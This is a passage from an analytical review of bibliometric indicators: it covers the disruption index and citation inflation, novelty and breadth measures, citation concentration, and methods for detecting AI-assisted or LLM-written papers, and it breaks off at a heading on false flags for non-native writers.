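Even with perfect databases, one extra reference can greatly change a paper's score. In the earlier example, F is 6, B is 3, R is 11 and the score is 0.15. Suppose the paper had also cited a very popular one. One of the six papers in F also cites that popular paper, so it moves to B. Another 80 papers that cite the popular paper join R. The new score is (5 − 4) / (5 + 4 + 91), or 0.01. The score has dropped by more than 90%, although the research is identical and the same nine papers cite it.

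Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, argue that something like this has happened to the whole literature. The average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. The number of papers has also grown, so the total number of citations made each year doubles about every 13.6 years. A paper needed about 55 citations to be in the top 1% in 1965, and about 125 in 2005. An author today therefore lists more references, and the most popular ones make R larger than they used to.

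The numerator, F − B, can't be larger than the number of papers that cite the focal paper, but R has no such limit. As R grows, positive and negative scores both move toward zero, which is why Petersen and colleagues say that the index converges on zero. Since the averages started well above zero, this convergence looks like a decline.

One way around the problem is to count how many papers score above zero, because R can't change the sign of a score. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of research on the question, describes a study of 41 million papers that did this. The share above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. This is some of the better evidence for a real decline, but citation inflation can still affect it, because longer reference lists also move papers from F to B, as in the example, and that can change the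 sign.

In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) simulated a growing scientific literature to test whether inflation alone could produce a decline. The simulated papers had publication dates and reference lists but no content, so none could be more original than another. Their average disruption score still fell by about as much as in the 2023 study. In a second set of simulations, the lists stopped growing once they reached 34 references, while the number of papers kept rising. The average score then stopped falling and began to rise. The simulations show that longer reference lists are enough to produce a decline, but not how much of the real decline they caused.

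Petersen and colleagues also compared regular papers in the journal *PNAS* with those in *PNAS Plus*, a longer, online-only format it introduced in 2011. The journal reviewed both kinds of paper in the same way. Among 18,644 papers from 2011 to 2015, the longer ones averaged 57 references and the others 41, while the two groups had similar numbers of authors and citations. The longer papers' scores were slightly closer to zero, and the difference in references accounted for the whole gap. Because authors chose the format, the longer papers may differ in other ways. The effect was also small, since doubling the reference list moved the score less than 0.003 closer to zero.

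#### The trend from 1995 to 2015

Petersen and colleagues then estimated the trend across about 7.8 million papers published between 1995 and 2015 in 1,000 large journals, adjusting for reference lists, citations and team size. The adjusted score showed no decline. It rose slightly after 2008 and ended 0.06 standard deviations above its 1995 level, which they describe as noise.

Wu and colleagues, who include Park, Leahey and Funk, raise two objections to this sample. It begins in 1995, after the steepest part of the reported decline. It also leaves out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, which may include some of the most disruptive work. Watson and Crick's paper on DNA, which had six references, would not have qualified.

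The objection about short reference lists is sound, but Petersen and colleagues had a reason for the cutoff. Very short lists often belong to editorials or incomplete records, which also caused major problems in SciSciNet. The objection about dates matters less here because the years from 1995 to 2015 are more useful for studying AI than the 1950s.

Both teams' regressions have another difficulty. If scientists now build more closely on earlier research and cite more of it as a result, longer reference lists are partly a result of the change that the index is supposed to detect. Adjusting for list length would then remove some of the real decline along with the inflation, while not adjusting would keep the inflation. Regression alone can't show which error is larger.

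#### The original team's corrections

The 2023 study tried to correct for citation inflation. One correction subtracted the number of references in the focal paper from R. In the example, the paper had ten references and now has eleven, so R drops from 91 to 80 and the score becomes 1/89, which still rounds to 0.01. Petersen and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, arguing that R grows with the number of papers multiplied by the length of their reference lists, so subtracting one list hardly changes it.

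In a stronger test in the reply, Park and colleagues removed all papers without references and used versions of the index that are less sensitive to R. The version that drops R still fell by 16 percentile points in Web of Science between 1945 and 2010 (the average paper moved down 16 places in a ranking of 100), and by almost 10 in SciSciNet. DI5, which ignores later papers that share fewer than five references with the focal paper, fell by 23 points in Web of Science and 17 in SciSciNet.

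However, percentiles can make a small change look large because most scores are very close to zero. Petersen and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study that used percentiles. Their simulations also suggest that citation inflation can explain the milder decline in the version without R. The results for DI5 are somewhat harder to dismiss, because a single popular reference is not enough to move a paper into B. But longer reference lists still make two papers more likely to share five references.

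### What 105 studies add

The original team often points out that many other researchers have found the same decline. To support this, the team relies mainly on an inventory by Wu and colleagues, who collected 1,587 works that cite four influential papers on disruption, searched for others by hand, and kept those with evidence about change over time. They classified 96 of the resulting 105 studies as showing a decline, three as showing an increase, one as showing no clear trend, and five as having mixed results.

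Many of these studies use the same records, so they are not the overwhelming evidence that independent studies would be. Wu and colleagues list 20 that used Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers, and seven that used SciSciNet, which was built from it. Most also use the disruption index or a closely related measure. If longer reference lists lower the index, they will lower it in all of these studies, and each repeated result will add little evidence.

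Wu and colleagues are also generous in what they count as evidence of a decline. They give the critique by Holst and colleagues a downward arrow because some decline remained after the critique's correction. They also give one to the first paper by Petersen and colleagues, which reproduced the decline in order to argue that it was an artifact. Another listed study found that journals of questionable quality publish less disruptive papers and have been growing, which is indirect evidence at best. Several studies of medical specialties only identified which decades had produced the most disruptive papers.

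The studies that don't use citations are more valuable because missing references and citation inflation can't explain their results. One study of the text of US patents found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines for car models, mobile phones, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints. But most of these studies aren't about science, so they are weak evidence about whether it has become less disruptive.

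The timing doesn't always match either. One study found that leading companies lost their position to rivals increasingly often from 1970 until the late 1990s. This kind of disruption fell only after about 2000, whereas papers' disruptiveness scores fell fastest much earlier. In a study of patents, the citation-based index declined steadily while a text-based measure rose and fell with the economy. If all these declines had a common cause, they should look more alike.

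Two studies of papers bear more directly on the dispute. One covers 1.09 million social science papers from 1997 to 2017 and found the decline in two text-based measures as well as in citations. The other measured how far the content of 665,000 papers by AI researchers departs from earlier work, and also found a decline. These results make it harder to believe that the whole trend comes from citations, but two studies are far fewer than 96.

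There are exceptions to the reported decline. Disruption scores in fetal surgery rose between 1975 and 2021. In AI research, average scores fell from 1950 to 2014 and then rose as deep learning came to dominate the field. Economics papers that used machine learning scored higher than other economics papers, and the gap widened after 2010. Patents on AI, however, became less disruptive over the past two decades.

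Wu and colleagues argue that these exceptions count against an artifact, because an artifact should appear in every field. This argument is only partly convincing, because an artifact caused by citation inflation could affect fields by different amounts. Fields differ in how fast they grow and how many references their papers have. A paper in a new field may also have few famous predecessors to cite, which keeps R small. To rule out an artifact, researchers would need to show that disruption rose in fields where reference lists grew as quickly as elsewhere.

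### A baseline for studies of AI

The regressions in Park and colleagues' reply estimate the decline for each year, so they show how much of it is recent. The table gives the total decline since 1945 for papers in Web of Science. Both columns adjust for papers without references, and the last column also adjusts for the same papers' scores in shuffled networks.

| Year | Fall since 1945 | Fall after also adjusting for shuffled scores |
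|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 0.051 | 0.023 |
| 1995 | 0.064 | 0.030 |
| 2010 | 0.082 | 0.044 |

In the first column, more than 60% of the fall had happened by 1980, before most scientists had a computer on their desk, so AI can't have caused that part. Between 1995 and 2010, the score fell by 0.018 in the first column, or a little over 0.001 a year, and by 0.014 in the other, or just under 0.001 a year. Petersen and colleagues found no meaningful decline from 1995 to 2015.

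A study of AI's effect should therefore assume a baseline trend for papers in general somewhere between no change and a fall of about 0.001 a year, not the much steeper average since 1945. If AI appears to have lowered disruption only under one end of this range, the finding depends on the unsettled question of how fast disruption was already falling, if at all. The range also applies only to similarly processed data. Including editorials or using a different database could change the trend by more than any likely effect of AI.

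It would be safer for researchers to estimate the earlier trend from their own data, using the same database and document types before and after scientists adopted AI, and to report the results with and without papers that have no references. The trend should be specific to the field, since scores in AI research were rising after 2014 while those in most fields were not. The regression by Park and colleagues ends in 2010 and the one by Petersen and colleagues ends in 2015, so extending them to 2022 means extrapolating over twelve and seven years, respectively.

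Average disruptiveness should also be reported with a count of highly disruptive papers. If AI helps scientists write twice as many ordinary papers and the number of breakthroughs stays the same, the average will fall even though science has lost nothing. The 2023 study reported a falling average and a steady number of highly disruptive papers in the decades before AI, but its top category includes all papers that score 1 because their references are missing.

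A study that compares papers from the same field and year does not need a baseline, but differences in the length of the papers' reference lists could still distort its results.

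## Indicators of novelty, breadth and citation concentration

Many indicators of novelty are based on the theory that new ideas are new combinations of existing knowledge, and that a paper's references show what it combined. Others compare the texts of papers. *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) sorts the methods into those based on citations, those based on text, and those that use both.

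### Unusual pairs of journals

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) scored 17.9 million papers by how unusual it was to cite the same journals together. For every pair of references in a paper, they noted the two journals and counted how often that year's papers cited those journals together. They then shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number each paper made and received, to see how often each pair would occur by chance. The score for a pair of journals is

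z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation

The expected count and the standard deviation come from the shuffled networks. In 1980, authors cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* together with *Experientia* much more often than expected by chance (z = 21.55), and with *Life Sciences* much less often (z = −17.67).

The median z of a paper's pairs measures how conventional the paper is. Its novelty score is the 10th percentile, which only the most unusual tenth of its pairs fall below, and the paper counts as novel if this score is negative. About 41% of papers from the 1980s and 1990s were novel by this measure, but fewer than 4% had a negative median, so even novel papers mostly cite ordinary combinations. Uzzi and colleagues found that highly conventional papers with some unusual pairs were the most likely to be highly cited. About 9.1% of them were among the 5% most cited,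 compared with 2.1% of papers that were low on both measures.

The size of z is hard to compare across years because it depends on how many papers there are. Suppose chance predicts 100 papers citing a certain pair, the actual number is 120, and the standard deviation is 10. Then z is 2. If the literature grows tenfold and nobody's habits change, the numbers become 1,000, 1,200 and about 32, and z rises to about 6. This may partly explain why the typical paper's median z rose from 69.0 in the 1980s to 99.5 in the 1990s. The sign of z is safer to compare. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) uses the sign to classify papers as novel, and judges conventionality only against papers from the same decade.

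Journals are also a crude stand-in for ideas. The indicator treats a *Nature* paper on bats and one on black holes as the same source. The indicator also works poorly for research published outside journals. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) leaves out the score of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, because that paper mainly cites conference proceedings. AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, so scores for AI-augmented papers that cite this work may be unreliable too.

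### New pairs of journals

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, count only pairs of journals that no earlier paper in their database cited together. They give more weight to pairs that seem harder to connect:

Novelty = sum of (1 − similarity of the two journals) over all new pairs

Wang and colleagues treat two journals as similar if authors tend to cite them alongside the same other journals. In one of their examples, papers from the previous three years cited journal 1 together with journals 3, 4 and 5 a total of 3, 0 and 5 times. For journal 2, the numbers were 6, 2 and 3. They compare the two lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if no journal was cited with both. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 18 + 0 + 15 = 33. Dividing by the vector lengths of the two lists, √34 and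 √49, gives 0.81. A paper that cites journals 1 and 2 together for the first time therefore gains only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 points, because the two were already often cited with the same journals.

A 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann scored much higher. They put a tissue-slicing tool inside an electron microscope to make three-dimensional images of brain tissue. Their paper cited 19 journals, which form 171 pairs. Nine of these pairs were new, and almost none of the newly paired journals had anything in common, so the paper scored 8.99 and ranked in the top 1% of its field. Most papers, including 89% of those published in 2001, have no new pairs and score zero. The indicator can therefore pick out a few unusual papers but can't rank the rest.

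Wang and colleagues exclude trivial combinations by ignoring the less-cited half of journals and requiring another paper to reuse the new journal pair within three years. The final score is therefore not available at publication, and it partly reflects how other scientists responded.

The score also tends to rise with the length of the reference list, because 20 journals form 190 pairs and 40 journals form 780. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that uses the share of pairs that are new, which is fairer for comparing papers with reference lists of different lengths.

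References may not show where an idea came from. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) describes interviews in which researchers traced the ideas behind their landmark papers on bibliometrics to practical problems and conversations with colleagues. In the paper's own test, a simplified version of the unusual-pairs score mostly agreed with experts' labels, while the new-pairs score mostly did not.

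Researchers can also look for new pairs of concepts. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* checks whether a paper is the first to link two concepts. A paper can do this even if it cites an ordinary mix of journals.

### Distance between texts

Embeddings allow researchers to measure distances between ideas without relying on journals. One method embeds the title or abstract of each of a paper's references and measures how far apart they are. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) instead embeds the subject headings that librarians use to index medical papers. Other methods compare a paper's own text with earlier texts. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) uses this formula for grant proposals in education research:

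Novelty = 1 − average cosine similarity to all earlier proposals in the same division

When a measure averages over all earlier work, its result depends only on how far the new proposal is from the average of past proposals. A copy of an eccentric old proposal therefore scores almost as high as the original did.

Measuring the distance to the most similar earlier document solves this, since a copy would score zero. But that distance tends to shrink as the archive grows, because every added document is another possible close match. Novelty would then appear to fall in any growing field unless researchers compared each paper with a fixed number of earlier ones.

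Text distances also depend on wording. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) acknowledges that an embedding "cannot fully separate idea content from the language used to express that content". If thousands of authors ask the same chatbot to polish their abstracts, the abstracts may become more alike even if the ideas do not.

These indicators can give very different results for the same papers. Pelletier and Wirtz (2022) applied several of them to about 1.5 million biomedical papers using *Novelpy*, a software package for calculating them. The scores were barely correlated, and their averages followed different trends over time. Pelletier and Wirtz warn that having so many indicators tempts researchers to choose the one that gives the result they want. A claim that novelty has fallen therefore means little if the indicator isn't named.

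### Three measures of breadth

Hao and colleagues measure breadth by knowledge extent. They average the coordinates of all the papers in a set to find its centre, then take the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

Knowledge extent = largest distance from the centre to any paper in the set

They call this the "diameter" of the set, though it is closer to a radius.

A common alternative is to measure the distance between every two papers and take the average:

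Mean pairwise distance = sum of the distances between all pairs / number of pairs

*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) uses this formula for sets of research ideas, with 1 minus cosine similarity as the distance.

Topic entropy needs no distances. Researchers assign each paper to a topic and calculate the share of papers, p, in each one:

Entropy = −sum of p × log₂(p) over all topics

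Entropy is zero if every paper is on the same topic, and highest if the papers are spread evenly over all topics. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of topics. The ten biologists in the earlier example started with an entropy of 3.32, or ten effective topics. After adopting AI, they had an entropy of 1.57, or 2.97 effective topics. The number is slightly below three because the biologists were split unevenly, with four on protein structure and three on each of the other two topics.

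The three measures can disagree even about simple sets. Suppose topics lie along a line and each set contains five papers. For the entropy, each position counts as a separate topic.

| Set | Positions | Knowledge extent | Mean pairwise distance | Topic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster with one outlier | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 8 | 4 | 0.72 |
| Even spread | 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| Two camps | 0, 0, 5, 10, 10 | 5 | 6 | 1.52 |

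The centre of the first set is at 2, so its outlier is 8 away. Four of its ten pairs are 10 apart and the other six are 0 apart, so the average distance between two papers is 4. In the evenly spread set, the centre is at 5 and the farthest papers are 5 away. The distances for its ten pairs add up to 50, so the average is 5.

The clustered set therefore has the largest knowledge extent, although four of its five papers are on the same topic. Clustering raises the score because it pulls the centre away from the outlier. Knowledge extent could thus go up if scientists abandoned most topics and only one kept working far from the rest.

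Mean pairwise distance is lowest for the clustered set, but it is higher for the two camps than for the even spread. Entropy is highest for the even spread, but five papers on five nearly identical topics would have the same entropy, 2.32. Entropy also depends on how finely the database divides topics. If "biology" were a single topic, the ten biologists would have an entropy of zero both before and after.

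Real samples contain many more papers, in hundreds of dimensions, so one outlier is unlikely to distort the result this much. Still, each sample's knowledge extent depends heavily on its farthest paper, which may have been included by mistake. Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, found a history book filed under physics in OpenAlex, the database that Hao and colleagues used. Taking the median over many samples protects Hao and colleagues' result against a few bad records, but not against errors common enough to appear in most samples. Their finding of a contraction is more credible because they also found lower entropy among AI-augmented papers.

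### Sets of equal size

A larger set of papers is more likely to include an extreme one, so its knowledge extent tends to be larger. If one physics paper in 1,000 is far from all the others, a random sample of 100 papers has about a 10% chance of including at least one such paper. The chance is 63% for 1,000 papers and nearly 100% for 10,000.

This matters for studies of AI because the groups differ greatly in size. Only 0.75% of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined were AI-augmented, so they drew 1,000 papers from each group in each field, and repeated this 1,000 times. If they had compared all the papers in each group, the papers without AI would probably have looked broader even if AI made no difference. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) compares sets of exactly ten hypotheses for the same reason.

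Entropy also tends to rise with sample size, since 100 papers assigned to one topic each can't cover more than 100 topics. Mean pairwise distance does not, but it is less precise in small samples.

Samples of equal size solve this problem but don't reflect the total amount of research. If AI helped scientists publish twice as many papers, the literature could cover more topics overall while a typical sample of 1,000 papers covered fewer. A narrower sample therefore doesn't prove that scientists have abandoned any topics.

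### The choice of embedding model

Treny Ortega tested ten embedding models on 500,000 papers from 26 disciplines. The arrangement of disciplines was largely similar across models, but the placement of individual papers was much less so. Within the same discipline and period, two models shared on average only about eight of the 25 papers closest to a given paper. This matters most for novelty indicators that compare a paper with its nearest neighbors.

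Breadth also depended on the embedding model. Treny Ortega measured each discipline's spread by the angles between its papers' embeddings, then compared every pair of disciplines under ten models. For 80.6% of the 325 pairs, at least two models ranked the disciplines in opposite order, consistently across different samples of papers. All ten models gave the same order for only 12.9% of pairs.

Many of these reversals involved small differences. When Treny Ortega counted only differences above 5%, the share of pairs with opposite answers fell to 29.5%, and above 10% it fell to 5.8%. The 4.63% contraction in knowledge extent is small enough that another model might reverse it.

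The comparison is inexact because Treny Ortega compared whole disciplines and used angles, which depend on the point from which they are measured. When Treny Ortega moved that point to the average position of all the papers, the number of pairs with opposite answers at the 5% threshold fell from 96 to 11. Knowledge extent uses straight-line distances from the set's own centre, so it doesn't have this weakness. The best test would be to recalculate knowledge extent for the same samples with several models.

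A paper's nearest neighbors depend about as much on the input text as on the model. Switching models replaced 68.8% of a paper's 25 nearest neighbors on average, while keeping the model and removing the abstract replaced 70.7%. If a database has abstracts for most of its recent papers but not for older ones, breadth could appear to change over time only because the availability of abstracts changed.

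### Citation concentration

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, is the usual measure of how unequally papers share citations. For n papers,

Gini = sum of the differences in citations between all pairs of papers / (n² × average citations)

Each pair of papers counts once, and the differences are absolute values. The result is 0 if all papers have the same number of citations and close to 1 if one paper among many has all the citations.

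The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market, squares each paper's share of the citations and adds up the results:

Herfindahl = sum of (paper's citations / all citations)²

It ranges from 1/n, when all papers have equal shares, to 1, when one paper has every citation. The table applies both measures to the earlier example of 100 citations and adds a set with many uncited papers.

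| Set | Gini | Herfindahl |
|---|---|---|
| Ten papers with 10 citations each | 0 | 0.10 |
| One paper with 91 citations and nine with 1 each | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Ten papers with 10 citations each and 90 with none | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Adding 90 uncited papers to the first set raises the Gini coefficient from 0 to 0.90 but leaves the Herfindahl index unchanged. The Gini coefficient therefore depends heavily on whether a study includes uncited papers. The Herfindahl index mostly reflects whether a few papers dominate, but it also falls as a field grows. If the number of papers doubles and the pattern of inequality stays the same, the index halves, which can be mistaken for attention spreading out.

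Citations also tend to have a higher Gini coefficient among new papers than among old ones, partly because new papers have fewer citations. If every paper were equally likely to attract each citation, chance alone would produce a Gini coefficient of about 0.18 when papers average ten citations and about 0.52 when they average one. Researchers who compare papers from 2025 with papers from 2015 should therefore use the same citation window for both and check whether the average number of citations has changed.

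Hao and colleagues found a higher Gini coefficient for AI-augmented papers. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, because those papers had more citations on average, which would tend to lower the coefficient.

### Why novelty and disruption can move in opposite directions

Li and colleagues studied 41 million papers and found that more novel papers had lower disruption scores on average in every broad field, period, team size and citation level they examined. They measured novelty by unusual pairs of journals, reversing the sign so that a higher score means a more novel paper.

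Li and colleagues think novel papers tend to be less disruptive because they usually take an established idea into a new area, where they don't compete with it. For example, a 2019 study of migrating waterfowl cited a famous 1995 paper on statistics. The study couldn't replace the statistical method, and it scored only 0.00005 for disruption. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, by contrast, cited mainstream work in logic and mathematics. It scored −13.75 for novelty but 0.71 for disruption, because it gave later researchers a new foundation to work from. Some papers score high on both measures, such as Watts and Strogatz's 1998 paper on small-world networks.

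To check whether the pattern only reflects different kinds of scientists, Li and colleagues examined 2,461 papers that had two versions, such as a conference paper and a later journal article. The disruption score fell by an average of 0.0009 for each point that novelty rose between versions. A ten-point rise would lower the score by 0.009, which is substantial because a score just above 0.02 puts a paper in the top 5%.

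Comparing versions of the same paper rules out differences between scientists, but not differences in reference lists. In Li and colleagues' example, the first version had 11 references and the second had 47. A longer list can bring in more distant journals and tends to lower the disruption score.

They also measured novelty as the largest distance between the fields of a paper's references, and got the same result with three different language models. But this check has the same weakness, because a maximum also tends to rise as the reference list gets longer. Comparing papers with equally long lists would be more convincing. Until someone does that, it is unclear how much of the relationship reflects the papers' ideas rather than a side effect of the formulas.

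The relationship can also reverse with a different measure of novelty. In *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers*, Chaofeng Wu (2025) embedded the full text of 105,082 economics papers and found that those far from their nearest neighbors were more likely to be disruptive. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other result, because a paper can differ in content from every earlier paper while citing a conventional set of journals, as Turing's did.

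A fall in disruption is therefore not evidence of a fall in novelty, or vice versa. Li and colleagues report that the share of papers with a positive novelty score rose from nearly 20% in 1965 to over 50% in 2020, while the share with a positive disruption score fell. They predict but do not show that AI will reinforce this pattern, because models trained on existing text are good at recombining ideas but poorly suited to replacing dominant ones. An AI tool that only lengthened reference lists could also raise the novelty indicator and lower the disruption indicator.

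## How studies detect which papers used AI

To compare papers that used AI with papers that didn't on any of these indicators, researchers first have to sort them into two groups. Databases have no field for AI use, so researchers infer it from titles, abstracts, references or prose. Every method misclassifies some papers, and these errors affect the comparison.

### AI as a research method

AI-augmented papers are the easier kind to find, because authors who classify cells with a neural network usually mention it in the abstract. Hao and colleagues trained the language model BERT to recognize such papers. They first trained it on papers from eight AI journals and conferences as examples of AI research, and on a random 1% of the remaining papers as examples of ordinary research. They then used the model to find other journals and conferences that publish mostly AI research, and trained it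 again on those. Each paper's final score is the average from two versions of the model, one applied to titles and the other to abstracts. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

Twelve people with experience in AI research checked a sample of 1,320 papers, with three people judging each paper. They almost always agreed with one another, and the model had an F1 score of 0.875 against their majority verdicts. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged papers that really used AI, with recall, the share of AI papers that the model flagged:

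F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that detects AI use from titles and abstracts can be wrong in both directions. Among its mistakes, it flagged a 2006 geology paper about deep uncertainty that used no AI, apparently because of the words "representing" and "deep". It also misses any AI use that authors leave out of the title and abstract.

*Artificial intelligence use and scientific innovation* (2026) proposes a two-part score based on AI terms in a paper's title and abstract and on its citations to AI literature. The citation part can flag papers that used an AI tool and cited its creators without mentioning AI in the abstract, but it can also flag papers that cite AI research only to criticize it. A bigger problem is that many novelty indicators also use references. If a soil biologist cites a machine-learning journal, that citation can raise both the paper's AI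 score and its novelty score, so the two scores are somewhat correlated because of how they are calculated.

### The base-rate problem

When few papers use AI, even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can be wrong about almost half the papers it flags. Suppose 0.75% of papers used AI, and a detector finds 85% of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 papers, 750 used AI, and the detector finds about 638 of those. It also flags about 496 of the other 99,250. So about 56% of the 1,134 flagged papers used AI.

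These false flags make any difference between AI papers and other papers look smaller than it is. If AI papers score 10 points higher than other papers on some indicator, the flagged group will average only about 5.6 points higher. The unflagged group contains hardly any AI papers, so the study will report roughly that difference.

This scaling works for averages, such as a mean disruption score. Knowledge extent depends on the farthest paper in a set, so it has no such simple correction. Wrongly flagged papers on ordinary topics would probably make the AI group look broader than it is, so the true contraction would probably be larger than 4.63%.

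The 0.5% in this example is an assumption, and an F1 score of 0.875 can't be used in its place, because F1 depends on the share of AI papers in the test sample. Hao and colleagues' sample must have had a far higher share than the literature does. For one group of 16 geology papers, they report an F1 score of 0.941, which is possible only if the model correctly flagged eight papers and made one mistake. If 0.75% of papers used AI, most random groups of 16 would contain none. The detector in the example would have an F1 score of 0.92 on a sample that was half AI papers, but only 0.68 on the whole literature. Its precision would be even lower for the 1980s, when AI papers were rarer.

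The 56% also holds only if the detector's errors are unrelated to the outcome, meaning that wrongly flagged papers score like other papers without AI. Such errors shrink a real difference, but errors related to the outcome can create a difference even when AI has no effect. Suppose the detector tends to flag mathematical papers by mistake, and these score 5 points lower than average. Since 44% of the flagged papers are false flags, the study will report that AI papers score 2.2 points lower.

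### Words that became unusually common

LLM-assisted papers are harder to find because the evidence is in the prose. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues adapted a method that epidemiologists use to count excess deaths. For each word, they calculated the share of biomedical abstracts that contained it, projected the 2021–2022 trend to 2024, and compared the projection with the actual share. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that at least 4.5% of abstracts were processed with an LLM.

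New research topics also change vocabulary, but they mostly bring new content words. During the Covid pandemic, the excess words were words like "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024, they were nearly all style words, mostly verbs and adjectives, that could appear in a paper on any subject. Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one of 222 rarer style words and found an excess of 11%. A separate group of ten common words gave the same figure. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that the version of their study published in 2025 put the minimum for 2024 at 13.5%.

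These figures are minimums because some LLM-assisted abstracts contain none of the marker words, and others would have contained them anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, correct for the abstracts that would have contained them anyway:

Share using an LLM ≥ (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

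In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. The excess of 17 percentage points could only come from the 67% of abstracts that wouldn't otherwise have used the word, so the minimum share of LLM-assisted abstracts rises from 17% to 0.17/0.67, or 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues then combine enough marker words that nearly every LLM-assisted paper should contain at least one, and treat the resulting minimum as an estimate of the actual share.

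In December 2025, 89% of the biomedical papers sampled from PubMed Central showed signs of LLM assistance by this method. The figures for whole years were 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. A paper can count because of a single edited paragraph, so these percentages don't measure how much of the text an LLM wrote.

The estimates depend on how often the words being counted would have appeared without LLMs. To compare countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed set of words. In 2025, 95% of papers contained at least one of them, and they estimated that 68% of papers used LLMs. This implies that they expected about 84% of papers to contain one of the words without LLMs. If the right expectation were 88%, the estimate would fall to 58%. They tested the method on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but the simulation treated the expected frequencies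 as known, so it didn't test the effect of getting them wrong. The claim that most recent biomedical papers show signs of LLM use is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 89%.

### Drift in the marker words

Use of "delve", the best-known sign of ChatGPT, rose by 1,500% between 2022 and 2024, according to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2026). *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) reports that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline after March and April 2024, when researchers publicly identified them as typical of LLMs. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), Bekkerman, Li and colleagues tracked 14,484 words in 2.5 million full papers. They found that 71 words rose and then dropped, including "delve", which peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Another 796 words surged after 2022, and 199 declined, including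 plain words such as "good" and "happen".

Use of "delve" fell in 2025, while the broader estimate of AI use in biomedical papers rose from 52% to 77%. Newer models may use the word less, and authors who know its reputation may delete it. A larger set of words is more robust than "delve" alone, but researchers still need to update it as models change and then rescore earlier years with the new set.

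The estimates can also be inflated by changes in how people write. People who read a lot of LLM prose may start to use words like "underscore" more often without using AI. A trend fitted to the years before ChatGPT can't account for this, so the method becomes less reliable each year.

### The share of machine-like text

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, estimate how much text an LLM has substantially changed. They took paragraphs written before ChatGPT, had an LLM reduce each one to an outline, and then had it write a new paragraph from the outline. This gave them human and machine versions of nearly the same content. They measured how often each word appears in sentences of each type, and looked for the mixture that best matches newer papers:

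Observed text = (1 − α) × human text + α × LLM text

Here α is the share of sentences that an LLM has substantially modified. In tests on mixtures with a known α of up to 25%, the method's error was under 3.5 percentage points. It estimated α at 2.4% to 3.4% for papers from November 2022, when the true figure was presumably close to zero. Asking an LLM only to proofread raised the estimate by about one percentage point, so the estimate mostly excludes light editing, which marker words might detect.

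The main weakness is that researchers have to guess how scientists use LLMs. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies that used this kind of method on computer science abstracts from early 2024. One estimated 35% and the other 18%, apparently because they used different prompts and models to produce the machine text.

### Labels for individual papers

Marker words and mixture models work best on a whole collection of papers. But to test whether LLM-assisted papers are less novel, researchers need a label or score for each paper, which must be based on much less text.

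Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, score each paper by the share of its text that looks LLM-generated. They describe the score as a proxy, not a record of which tools the authors used. Papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, already had scores above zero, and those with higher scores tended to be less disruptive. The score therefore mostly reflected other features of the writing, and those features were related to disruptiveness. This kind of error can make AI appear to have an effect when it has none. Yan and Ni compare each author's papers over time, which controls for the author's fixed habits but not for changes in how the author writes.

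Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, label authors rather than individual papers. They trained a detector on abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten, and they count an author as an LLM user from the first flagged abstract onward. This rule makes prolific authors more likely to be mislabeled as users, which matters in a study of productivity. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of abstracts, an author with two abstracts has a 4% chance of a false label, while an author with twenty has a 33% chance. Kusumegi and colleagues recognize that the timing of adoption may depend on productivity, that they can't tell which co-author used the LLM, and that they almost certainly miss heavily edited text. They report that the link between LLM use and productivity holds under other detection methods and thresholds, although its size varies.

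#### False flags for non-native writers

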